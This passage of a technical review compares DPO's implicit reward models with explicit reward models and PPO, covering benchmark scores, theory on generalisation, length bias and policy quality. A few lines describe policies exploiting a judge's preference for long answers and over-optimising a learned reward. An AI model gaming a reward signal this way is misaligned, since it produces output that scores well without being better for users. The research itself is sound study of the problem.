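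RewardBench includes implicit models far larger than those of Lin and colleagues. In the Tülu 2 family, the overall score rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 73.4 at 13 billion and 76.1 at 70 billion. In the Qwen1.5 family, it barely changed, from 68.7 at 7 billion to 69.8 at 14 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion. Neither family has explicit counterparts in this comparison, so we cannot tell from these scores whether the gap between implicit and explicit models closes with size.

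*RM-Bench* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about DPO. It tested nearly 40 models on whether they could detect subtle differences in content and rank responses without being biased by style. DPO models did better than their explicit counterparts. Style easily skewed the rankings of leading explicit models, and one family, Skywork-Reward, scored only 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer.

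*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using mostly unpublished prompts and asking models to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark. The highest-scoring models are explicit reward models and language models instructed to act as judges. Some results are labelled "Tulu 8B DPO", but these also come from explicit models, which Malik and colleagues built by training a DPO-trained model to output a score. With their full preference data, the best of these scored 68.7%, against 68.2% for the best model that started from the supervised fine-tuned version, so prior DPO training gave almost no advantage. The AuxDPO experiments score implicit models on RewardBench 2 but include no explicit models for comparison.

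### Adapting to different preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt their rankings to what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to the same task that differed in stylistic features such as formality, length and technicality. They then wrote prompts that each made a different response the best choice. For example, a short formal definition of armed robbery suits a user preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits one planning a workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li also paraphrased each prompt twice to see whether the rankings stayed the same.

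The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses. Pairwise accuracy measures how often the model ranks the best response above each of the others, taken one at a time, and best-of-N accuracy measures how often it ranks the best response above all three.

| Model | Kind | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tülu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
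| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Random guessing | | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The DPO models ranked responses only slightly better than chance, but their rankings were stable. They put all four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt 55.9% and 58.8% of the time, about as often as the Skywork model (58.0%). This suggests that their rankings reflected a consistent preference that mostly did not depend on what the user had asked for.

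The 14.6-point gap in pairwise accuracy between the Skywork model and Tülu-3-8B-DPO overstates the effect of using an explicit reward instead of an implicit one. Half of that gap is between the Skywork model and Tülu-3-8B-RM, which are both explicit. Comparing the two Tülu models is fairer because they share a backbone, and the explicit one leads by 7.3 points. However, they may still have been trained on different preference pairs or tuned with unequal care.

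Explicit reward models can also rank responses poorly. RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3% on RewardBench but no better than chance here. Its rankings stayed the same across the three phrasings only 0.6% of the time, close to the 0.2% expected from random orderings, so the model may have been run incorrectly.

The same caution applies to every leaderboard, because the models differ in their base models, preference data and training settings as well as in the form of the reward. They also differ in purpose, since developers usually train explicit models to score responses and DPO models to write them.

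Lin and colleagues removed most of these differences by testing their own Gemma 2B models on RewardBench. The explicit model averaged 69.4% accuracy against the implicit model's 63.8% after training on UltraFeedback, and 68.5% against 61.6% after training on HH-RLHF. But after training on Arena, the implicit model led 60.1% to 56.3%, mostly because it scored 73.6% on reasoning against the explicit model's 62.0%. With matched training data, the explicit model usually wins by several points, but the choice of data can reverse the result.

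### Ranking without the reference model

Lambert and colleagues tested 14 DPO models without the reference model, ranking responses by the policy's own probability for them. Every model became less accurate, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points, and accuracy on safety fell by as much as 48.7 points. Using a similar but incorrect reference model was even worse, and reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

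Reasoning was the exception, and 11 of the 14 models improved there without the reference model. Many reasoning pairs consist of a correct program and a buggy copy that differs by only one or two tokens. A good language model may already assign the buggy version a lower probability, so the policy's own probabilities are informative. The three Qwen1.5 models also gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat. Their developers did not clearly document which reference model they had used, so a mismatched reference model may partly explain the low chat score in the RewardBench table.

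Ranking responses by implicit reward and ranking them by probability can give different results even when DPO fits the preferences perfectly. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and response B, which is longer, a probability of 10⁻³⁰. People prefer B 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, DPO fits this preference by raising B's probability relative to A's by a factor of about a million. B's implicit reward is then 1.39 higher than A's, which is the correct margin. But A started out 10 billion times as probable as B, so the policy still makes A about 10,000 times as probable.

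Chen and colleagues (2024) measure ranking accuracy by the policy's own likelihood in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The title therefore refers to the likelihoods a trained policy assigns to responses and doesn't imply that the implicit reward ranks them wrongly. The paper's accuracy figures are not comparable with those of Lin and colleagues.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

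Ranking accuracy does not measure the size of the reward margins, and that size determines how far RLHF moves the policy. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different policies.

One of the six sections of RewardBench 2 tests the margins between scores, using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the correct answers. If a model scores "red" much higher than the other correct colors, a policy trained on its scores might learn to give only that answer.

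A reward model's accuracy predicts how well it picks the best of several responses more reliably than it predicts the quality of a policy trained with it. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and had each one pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their picks did. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% gave policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

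*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found an even weaker connection for the original RewardBench. Among the top models, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF. The three-point gap that Lin and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence by itself of how much better a policy would be. All 17 reward models in the PPO experiment were explicit, so the experiment did not test whether an implicit reward of similar accuracy would train an equally good policy.

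## Why do the two kinds generalise differently?

Explicit reward models usually rank unfamiliar responses more accurately than implicit ones, even when the two share a starting model, training data and loss. Some researchers think this is because implicit models are harder to train, since they use the same probabilities to rank responses and to generate them. Razin and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) dispute this explanation and argue that implicit models depend too much on the exact wording of a response.

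### The case that generating is harder than judging

Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference training, using a maze as an example. A reward model for routes only has to learn that routes reaching the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

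They found in their experiments that a separate reward model helped, although in theory it should not. If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training is exact, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy, however few comparisons there are. Sampling new responses adds no human judgements either, because a reward model trained on the original pairs supplies the labels.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, comparing an offline and an online version of DPO so that the training algorithm could not explain any difference in results. In the offline version, the policy learned directly from the labelled pairs. In the online version, a round of iterative DPO, an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs judged 25 new summaries for each prompt. With the same starting model and number of training steps, the online version produced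 better summaries according to GPT-4o. The explicit model's labels even improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the original pairs.

The researchers then tested two other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, which suggests that extra samples didn't help simply by making training easier. The explicit model's labels still improved the DPO policy when every training summary came from a single model, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend on the explicit model making better use of varied data.

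Swamy and colleagues conclude that a simple reward takes fewer comparisons to learn than the policy that is optimal for it. RLHF first finds a simple reward, which limits its search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Because both models had the same architecture, this argument also assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. As evidence that judging summaries is simple, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did.

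On held-out pairs, an explicit model ranked responses more accurately than an implicit one that used log π(y | x) without a reference model, and adding the reference model reduced accuracy further. The three models came in the same order when used to pick the best of many summaries. Swamy and colleagues again attribute this to the implicit models having to learn something more complex.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, similarly reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. It also attributes inefficient learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens, and proposes removing the softmax from the implicit reward.

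### Ranking responses without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can judge responses well without being able to generate good ones. Their Theorem 1 (unrelated to DPO's Theorem 1) concerns tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one.

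Multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct response by exp(δ / β), then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one, produces such a model. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct response has grown by at most a factor of exp(δ / β). If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, then with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 the new model answers correctly about 7.4 times in a million, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

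This example depends on the narrow margin. With a margin of 2, the factor is 485 million, and the same construction gives a policy that answers correctly 99.8% of the time. A model that separated all correct responses from all incorrect ones by that much would also be a good generator, unless the reference model's chance of success were far smaller than one in a million. But ranking accuracy only measures whether the model puts the two responses in each test pair in the right order.

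Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known method quickly finds one in every network. The team trained Pythia-1B as both an implicit and an explicit reward model on 1,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect route through a network of ten points. On 200 held-out pairs, the implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model then wrote one route for each training and held-out network, but none was a correct cycle.

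These results refute the claim that implicit models must rank poorly because they have to learn to generate. They do not show that implicit models learn to rank from as few comparisons as explicit ones, since the theorem proves only that a suitable policy exists and the experiment covers one artificial task. That task may also suit implicit models. A faulty route often contains a step between two unconnected points, which a reward summed over tokens can penalise, whereas the faults in an essay are often harder to locate.

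Swamy and colleagues' claim about policies also still holds, because a policy does have to generate responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between generating and judging may explain why DPO policies perform worse than RLHF policies, but they reject it as an explanation of ranking accuracy.

### How one training pair changes other rewards

Razin and colleagues start their own explanation with a single training step. They ask how updating the model on one pair of responses, y⁺ and y⁻, to a prompt x changes the reward of a different response ȳ to a prompt x̄. To simplify the calculation, they keep the backbone fixed, so training changes only the linear layer u in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix in the implicit one.

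For the explicit model,

change in reward = η g × h(x̄, ȳ) · [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ],

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the current rewards give to the wrong ordering of the training pair. The reward of ȳ rises if its hidden representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Language models often represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so an explicit model can apply what it learned from one phrase to a synonym.

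For the implicit model,

change in reward ≈ η g β² × [ S(y⁺) − S(y⁻) ],

S(v) = Σ_k Σ_l ρ(k, l) × h(x̄, ȳ before token k) · h(x, v before token l).

The double sum compares every token of the new response with every token of a training response v. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves. If a is the token in the new response and b is the token in the training response,

ρ = m − p_b(a) − p_a(b) + Σ_t p_a(t) × p_b(t).

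Here m is 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise. The distribution p_a gives the model's probability for each token t at a's position in the new response, and p_b does the same at b's position in the training response.

When the two tokens match, ρ is positive, and the term works much as it does in an explicit model. When they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would be probable in the other's place, as with synonyms. Training on a chosen response can then lower the reward of a paraphrase.

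Suppose the model answers a question with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never", and we train it on one pair in which "Yes" is chosen and "No" is rejected. The hidden representation before the answer has length 1. For the explicit model, let the representations after the four answers be (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (−1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.1), respectively.

| Answer | Probability before | ρ with "Yes" | ρ with "No" | Change in implicit reward, in units of ηgβ² | Change in explicit reward, in units of ηg |
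|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| No | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The implicit model lowers the reward for "Sure" by exactly as much as the reward for "Never", even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes", so it hasn't learned whether "Sure" or "Never" is better. The explicit model raises the reward for "Sure" and lowers it for "Never".

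The same calculation suggests that removing the softmax would make the implicit reward a sum of raw token scores, with ρ equal to 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others. Training the model on "Yes" would then leave the reward for "Sure" unchanged instead of lowering it.

### Responses made of new tokens

Theorem 2 of the same paper extends this example to a whole training set. It assumes that the backbone is fixed, every training response is one token long, both models can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test responses are single tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

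Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%. Each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and the training pairs never change the difference between the scores of two unseen tokens. Their implicit rewards therefore remain tied, even with better hidden representations, and a tie counts as half a success.

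The explicit model uses the same weights u for every response. Training turns u towards the direction that separates the chosen representations from the rejected ones most widely, so the model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. That could be all of them if the backbone organises responses by meaning, but otherwise the theorem guarantees nothing.

In practice, new responses share many tokens with the training data, and developers usually train the backbone too. According to Razin and colleagues, Im and Li (2024) prove in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise to unseen prompts if the responses are the same as in training. In the example, training has already changed the rows for "Yes" and "No", so a new prompt with a similar hidden representation gets the correct margin. Razin and colleagues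 consider new responses the more realistic case.

In their next experiment, the researchers tested both cases without fixing the backbone. They returned to the Persona prompts and wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement. The chosen responses included "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: no". They trained four small language models on 80 prompts, then tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

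Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%. Theorem 2 predicts 50% for unseen tokens, so the implicit models had reversed the preference rather than just failed to learn it.

The choice of words may have contributed to this extreme result. In training, two of the four rejected responses and none of the chosen ones began with "My". Both paraphrases that expressed agreement also began with "My", so an implicit model that had learned to penalise that opening would wrongly mark them down. It would still be relying on superficial wording, but different paraphrases might not have produced a complete reversal.

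### Results on real preference data

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on real preference data, starting from six instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For general chat, they used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. To create token-level shifts, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one did not preserve the meaning. For domain shifts, they used the mathematics and code pairs in RewardBench and RewardMATH, a separate set of mathematics pairs.

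They also trained models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. For these models, RewardBench mathematics counted as a token-level shift, while code and all the UltraFeedback test sets counted as domain shifts. The table gives averages over the six language models and three random seeds. The margin is the average absolute difference between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of that model's rewards so that models with different reward scales can be compared.

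| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
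| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The token-level results fit the theory. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models beat the implicit ones by 10.8 points on paraphrases, 5.0 on Spanish and 2.9 on French. They also led on the original test responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this to new wording, since these responses resemble the training data in meaning but use different tokens. The largest gap, 47 points, appeared when models trained on RewardMATH were tested on RewardBench mathematics. But this is a less controlled test of wording than the paraphrases, because the pairs come from another dataset.

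Under domain shift, the implicit models did better on average, but not on every test set. After training on UltraFeedback, they led by 22.4 points on RewardBench mathematics and 7.6 on code, but the two kinds were level on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models led by 13.6 points on code but trailed slightly on all four chat test sets, where both kinds scored below 50%.

Razin and colleagues do not establish the cause of this advantage. It may arise because sensitivity to individual tokens helps with code, where the two programs in a RewardBench pair often differ by only a token or two.

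The explicit models had wider margins in every row. The paper cites a proof that reinforcement learning is slow when rewards vary little, so wider margins could help when training a policy. But wider margins do not mean that the rankings are right. In the last row, the explicit models ranked pairs no better than chance, yet their margins averaged 0.76.

Razin and colleagues ran variants with Llama 3.1 8B to rule out two other causes. The first was that an implicit reward uses the hidden representations before each token, which might be misleading because they do not capture the whole response. However, an explicit model that averaged the representations over the whole response behaved much like the standard explicit model. The second was the reference model, but removing it from the implicit reward did not remove the pattern. Swamy and colleagues found that the reference model reduces accuracy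 somewhat, which is compatible with this result because their implicit model without one was still less accurate than the explicit model.

Results from another variant suggest that the linear layer is not essential. Its reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. Like an implicit reward, this uses the unembedding matrix and the softmax, but it always scores the same token, "Yes", after the model has read the whole response. When trained on UltraFeedback, these models were 66.6% accurate under token-level shifts, almost the same as the standard explicit models. The variant used a different training loss, so the comparison is less controlled.

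### Two conflicts with the earlier comparison

Lin and colleagues had found the two kinds equally accurate on familiar data and the explicit kind better on other datasets. Razin and colleagues found an explicit advantage on familiar chat data and an implicit advantage in some new domains. The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 22,000 to 340,000 | 1,000 or 2,000 |
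| Passes through the data | One for explicit models, two for implicit | Five for both |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for explicit models, 10⁻⁶ for implicit | 10⁻⁶ for both |
| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar test data | Mostly other chat, question-answering and summarisation data | Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code |

The first conflict is smaller if we compare results on UltraFeedback alone. On that dataset, Lin and colleagues' explicit models averaged 80.5% accuracy and their implicit models 78.8%, a lead of 1.7 points for the explicit models. In the other study, the explicit models led by 10.6 points. Lin and colleagues found parity overall because their implicit models were slightly ahead on the other two datasets.

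The amount of training data could explain much of the difference on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues used 170 times as many pairs as Razin and colleagues, so their test responses probably contained less wording that was new to the models. Razin and colleagues' models ranked over 99% of their small training sets correctly, which they could have done by memorising particular words. Explicit models also did better in Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment when pairs were scarce.

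But data size cannot be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues' implicit models did slightly better than their explicit ones on Arena, the smallest of the three training sets. The training settings could matter too, since Lin and colleagues chose them separately for each kind of model. Razin and colleagues repeated their chat experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with higher and lower learning rates and values of β and found the same pattern, but they did not vary the number of pairs in these checks.

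The second conflict mostly comes from different uses of "unfamiliar". Moving from one chat dataset to another changes the wording and the prompts, but many of the same qualities still make an answer good. In that respect, much of Lin and colleagues' test resembles a token-level shift, where explicit models did better in both studies. However, Lin and colleagues' Arena-trained implicit model beat the explicit one on RewardBench's reasoning section, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' domain-shift results.

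### Length as a surface cue

A reward model can also rely on a response's length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied this in Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO on dialogues from HH-RLHF and summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The trained policies wrote responses about twice as long.

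Park and colleagues then measured how strongly the implicit reward correlated with response length. They found little or no correlation on responses from the preference data, but on responses from the trained policy, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. A test on held-out preference pairs would therefore have missed the problem.

Part of this correlation arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio equals the KL divergence, so each additional token tends to increase the total. If each token adds 0.1 to the log ratio on average, then at β = 0.1 a 100-token response has an implicit reward of 1 and a 200-token response has a reward of 2, even if the extra tokens do not improve it. Stiennon and colleagues found that explicit models can also favour length. Park and colleagues did not train an explicit model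 for comparison, so their results do not show that implicit models have the stronger length bias.

Their remedy adds a term for length to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻| ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen response is longer, the added term already accounts for some of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. If the chosen response is shorter, the policy has more to learn. This kept responses much closer to their original length. At about the same average length, the corrected policies had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries than standard DPO with a stronger KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge.

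On the dialogues, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of responses within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. With the length correction, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of quality. Their method only corrects for a cue that developers already know about and can measure, so it would not help with an unexpected bias, such as one against responses that begin with "My".

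## Does DPO produce a worse policy than training on an explicit reward?

DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs usually produces a somewhat worse policy than PPO with an explicit reward. Running DPO on fresh responses from the policy closes most of the gap, but those responses need labels, which often come from an explicit reward model. The first experiments, in 2023, favoured DPO, but their PPO baselines were weak.

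### Ranking responses and writing them

Razin and colleagues showed that a model can rank responses well and still write poor ones. A policy can also write good responses while ranking some pairs wrongly. Suppose a policy gives a good answer 99% of the time and two poor answers, P and Q, 0.9% and 0.1% of the time. The reference model made P and Q equally probable, and people prefer Q. The implicit reward wrongly ranks P above Q, but correcting this would change at most 1% of the policy's answers.

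Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that a policy can rank responses more accurately than another and still write worse ones. They compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, with online training, which samples responses from the policy as it learns. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the preference data correctly, and the online policies less than 50%, but the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with response quality. Tang and colleagues suggest that an online policy never becomes a good classifier because, once it learns to separate the responses in one batch, it starts to write different ones, which become its new training data.

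As Malik and colleagues also found, a more accurate explicit reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mix of preference data, which raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy PPO trained with it averaged 61.6 across 11 benchmarks, slightly below the 62.2 for the policy trained with the weaker reward model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses, but it raised the policy's average only to 62.8, mostly by improving its mathematics scores.

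### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 large had to complete film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could plot the reward each policy earned against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the true reward directly.

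That last result is better evidence about PPO's training than about the implicit reward. PPO was optimising the true reward with a KL penalty, and no policy can earn more true reward than the exact solution of that objective at the same KL divergence. If DPO did better after training only on preference pairs, PPO must have stopped well short of the optimum.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J model, while DPO's fell less. When DPO and PPO were compared directly, the winner could depend on the judge. Humans preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, while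 GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't.

Rafailov and colleagues then gave the same two policies news articles to summarise. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO did worse even though it had also trained on extra Reddit prompts without preference labels.

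For the third task, dialogue, the researchers had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. They tried a publicly available one, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. Instead, they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. These experiments showed that DPO was competitive and much simpler, but they could not show that it beat a well-tuned PPO. Song and colleagues later found PPO ahead of DPO on the same Reddit summarisation task.

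### How much PPO depends on tuning

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while companies had built their most successful products with PPO. They first worked on improving PPO. On a set of introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% within five attempts before reinforcement learning and 18.0% after a basic version of PPO, so comparing DPO with that version would have made PPO look harmful. The model solved 44.4% when the researchers normalised the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better each response was than expected), used larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy.

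Tuning mattered much less for dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the responses with a reward model not used in training. The same three changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611, well below even the basic version of PPO. Iterative DPO reached 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between DPO and tuned PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

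On a safety dataset, only 55.4% of DPO's responses were safe when the reference model had been trained on text from a different source than the preference data, compared with 99.5% for PPO from the same starting point. Fine-tuning the reference model on safe responses from the preference data before running DPO raised the safe share to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. PPO's responses were still considerably more helpful.

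The largest differences were in programming, where a program's test results replaced the learned reward. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO used the same tests to label five programs per problem, and used a correct solution from the dataset when all five failed. The table shows the share of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts.

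| Code Llama model | Supervised fine-tuning only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

On a harder set of competition problems, ordinary DPO reduced the 34B model's success rate from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO raised the success rate to 22.4%. DPO failed seriously here, but neither method used a learned explicit reward model, so the results don't show that such a model is better than an implicit one.

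### The same labels for both methods

Ivison and colleagues controlled the data more tightly. Starting from Tülu 2 13B, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO's reward model learned from exactly the same labelled pairs as DPO, and PPO took its prompts from the same dataset. These are the average scores across the 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8:

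| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since DPO's score differed by 6.3 points between its worst and best datasets.

The difference between PPO and DPO also varied widely by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, perhaps because its policies were much more likely to work through a problem step by step. It scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness, mostly because of an 8-point deficit when trained on Nectar. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the DPO policy became much less safe than the starting model and the PPO policy declined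 less. With the other four datasets, the two methods were about equally safe.

PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy. Starting from Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model scored 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model scored 65.8.

### Three differences in one comparison

A comparison of DPO with PPO usually changes several things at once. PPO learns from an explicit reward instead of an implicit one. It trains on its own fresh responses, known as on-policy sampling. It can also use prompts for which nobody has labelled any responses. The studies differ in which of these they hold fixed:

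| Comparison | Form of the reward | Source of the responses | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues: DPO and PPO on summaries | Differs | Differs | PPO has extra ones |
| Ivison and colleagues: DPO and PPO on one dataset | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Tang and colleagues: offline and online training | Labels come from different models | Differs | Same |
| Tang and colleagues: online data in original and shuffled order | Same | Same responses, different order | Same |
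| Lin and colleagues: implicit and explicit labellers | Differs | Both on-policy | Same |
| Ivison and colleagues: PPO with different prompts | Same | Both on-policy | Differs |

The update rule changes too, from DPO's loss to PPO's. Hybrid methods can keep the DPO loss and change only one of the other ingredients.

### On-policy sampling

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss and the same starting model for both offline and online training. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model labelled all the original pairs. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training used a smaller preference model, trained on the same pairs, to label new responses from the policy. The gold model had 11 billion parameters, and the policy and the preference model had 770 million each.

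Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks (one summarisation, three dialogue) and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was widest for summarisation and helpful dialogue. Both methods eventually over-optimised.

The researchers then saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The responses and the explicit model's labels were unchanged, but the policy was no longer trained on each response at the point when it was likely to generate that response. On three of the four tasks, it did little better than a policy trained offline in the ordinary way. The explicit model's labels and the wider range of responses therefore cannot account for most of the gap. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses need not come from the latest version of the policy.

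Training on better responses did not help either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. It did better when at least one response came from the starting model. DPO users can apply this finding without reinforcement learning by collecting comparisons of responses that their own model is likely to write.

Sampling also lets the KL penalty act on responses outside the data, as Song and colleagues argued. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that chose among eight responses to each of eight prompts. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

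### Online DPO and D2PO

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, tested whether the benefit of fresh responses depends on PPO. They trained an explicit reward model on 50,000 preference pairs and used it in two ways. PPO received its scores as rewards. Online DPO sampled two responses from the current policy, let the reward model choose the better one, and applied the DPO loss to the pair. Ordinary DPO used only the original 50,000 pairs. Each task had a known true reward, with higher scores better:

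| Task | DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as many different nouns as possible | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Use as many words as possible from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Write text that a large model finds more probable than a small one does | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Solve an arithmetic expression step by step | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

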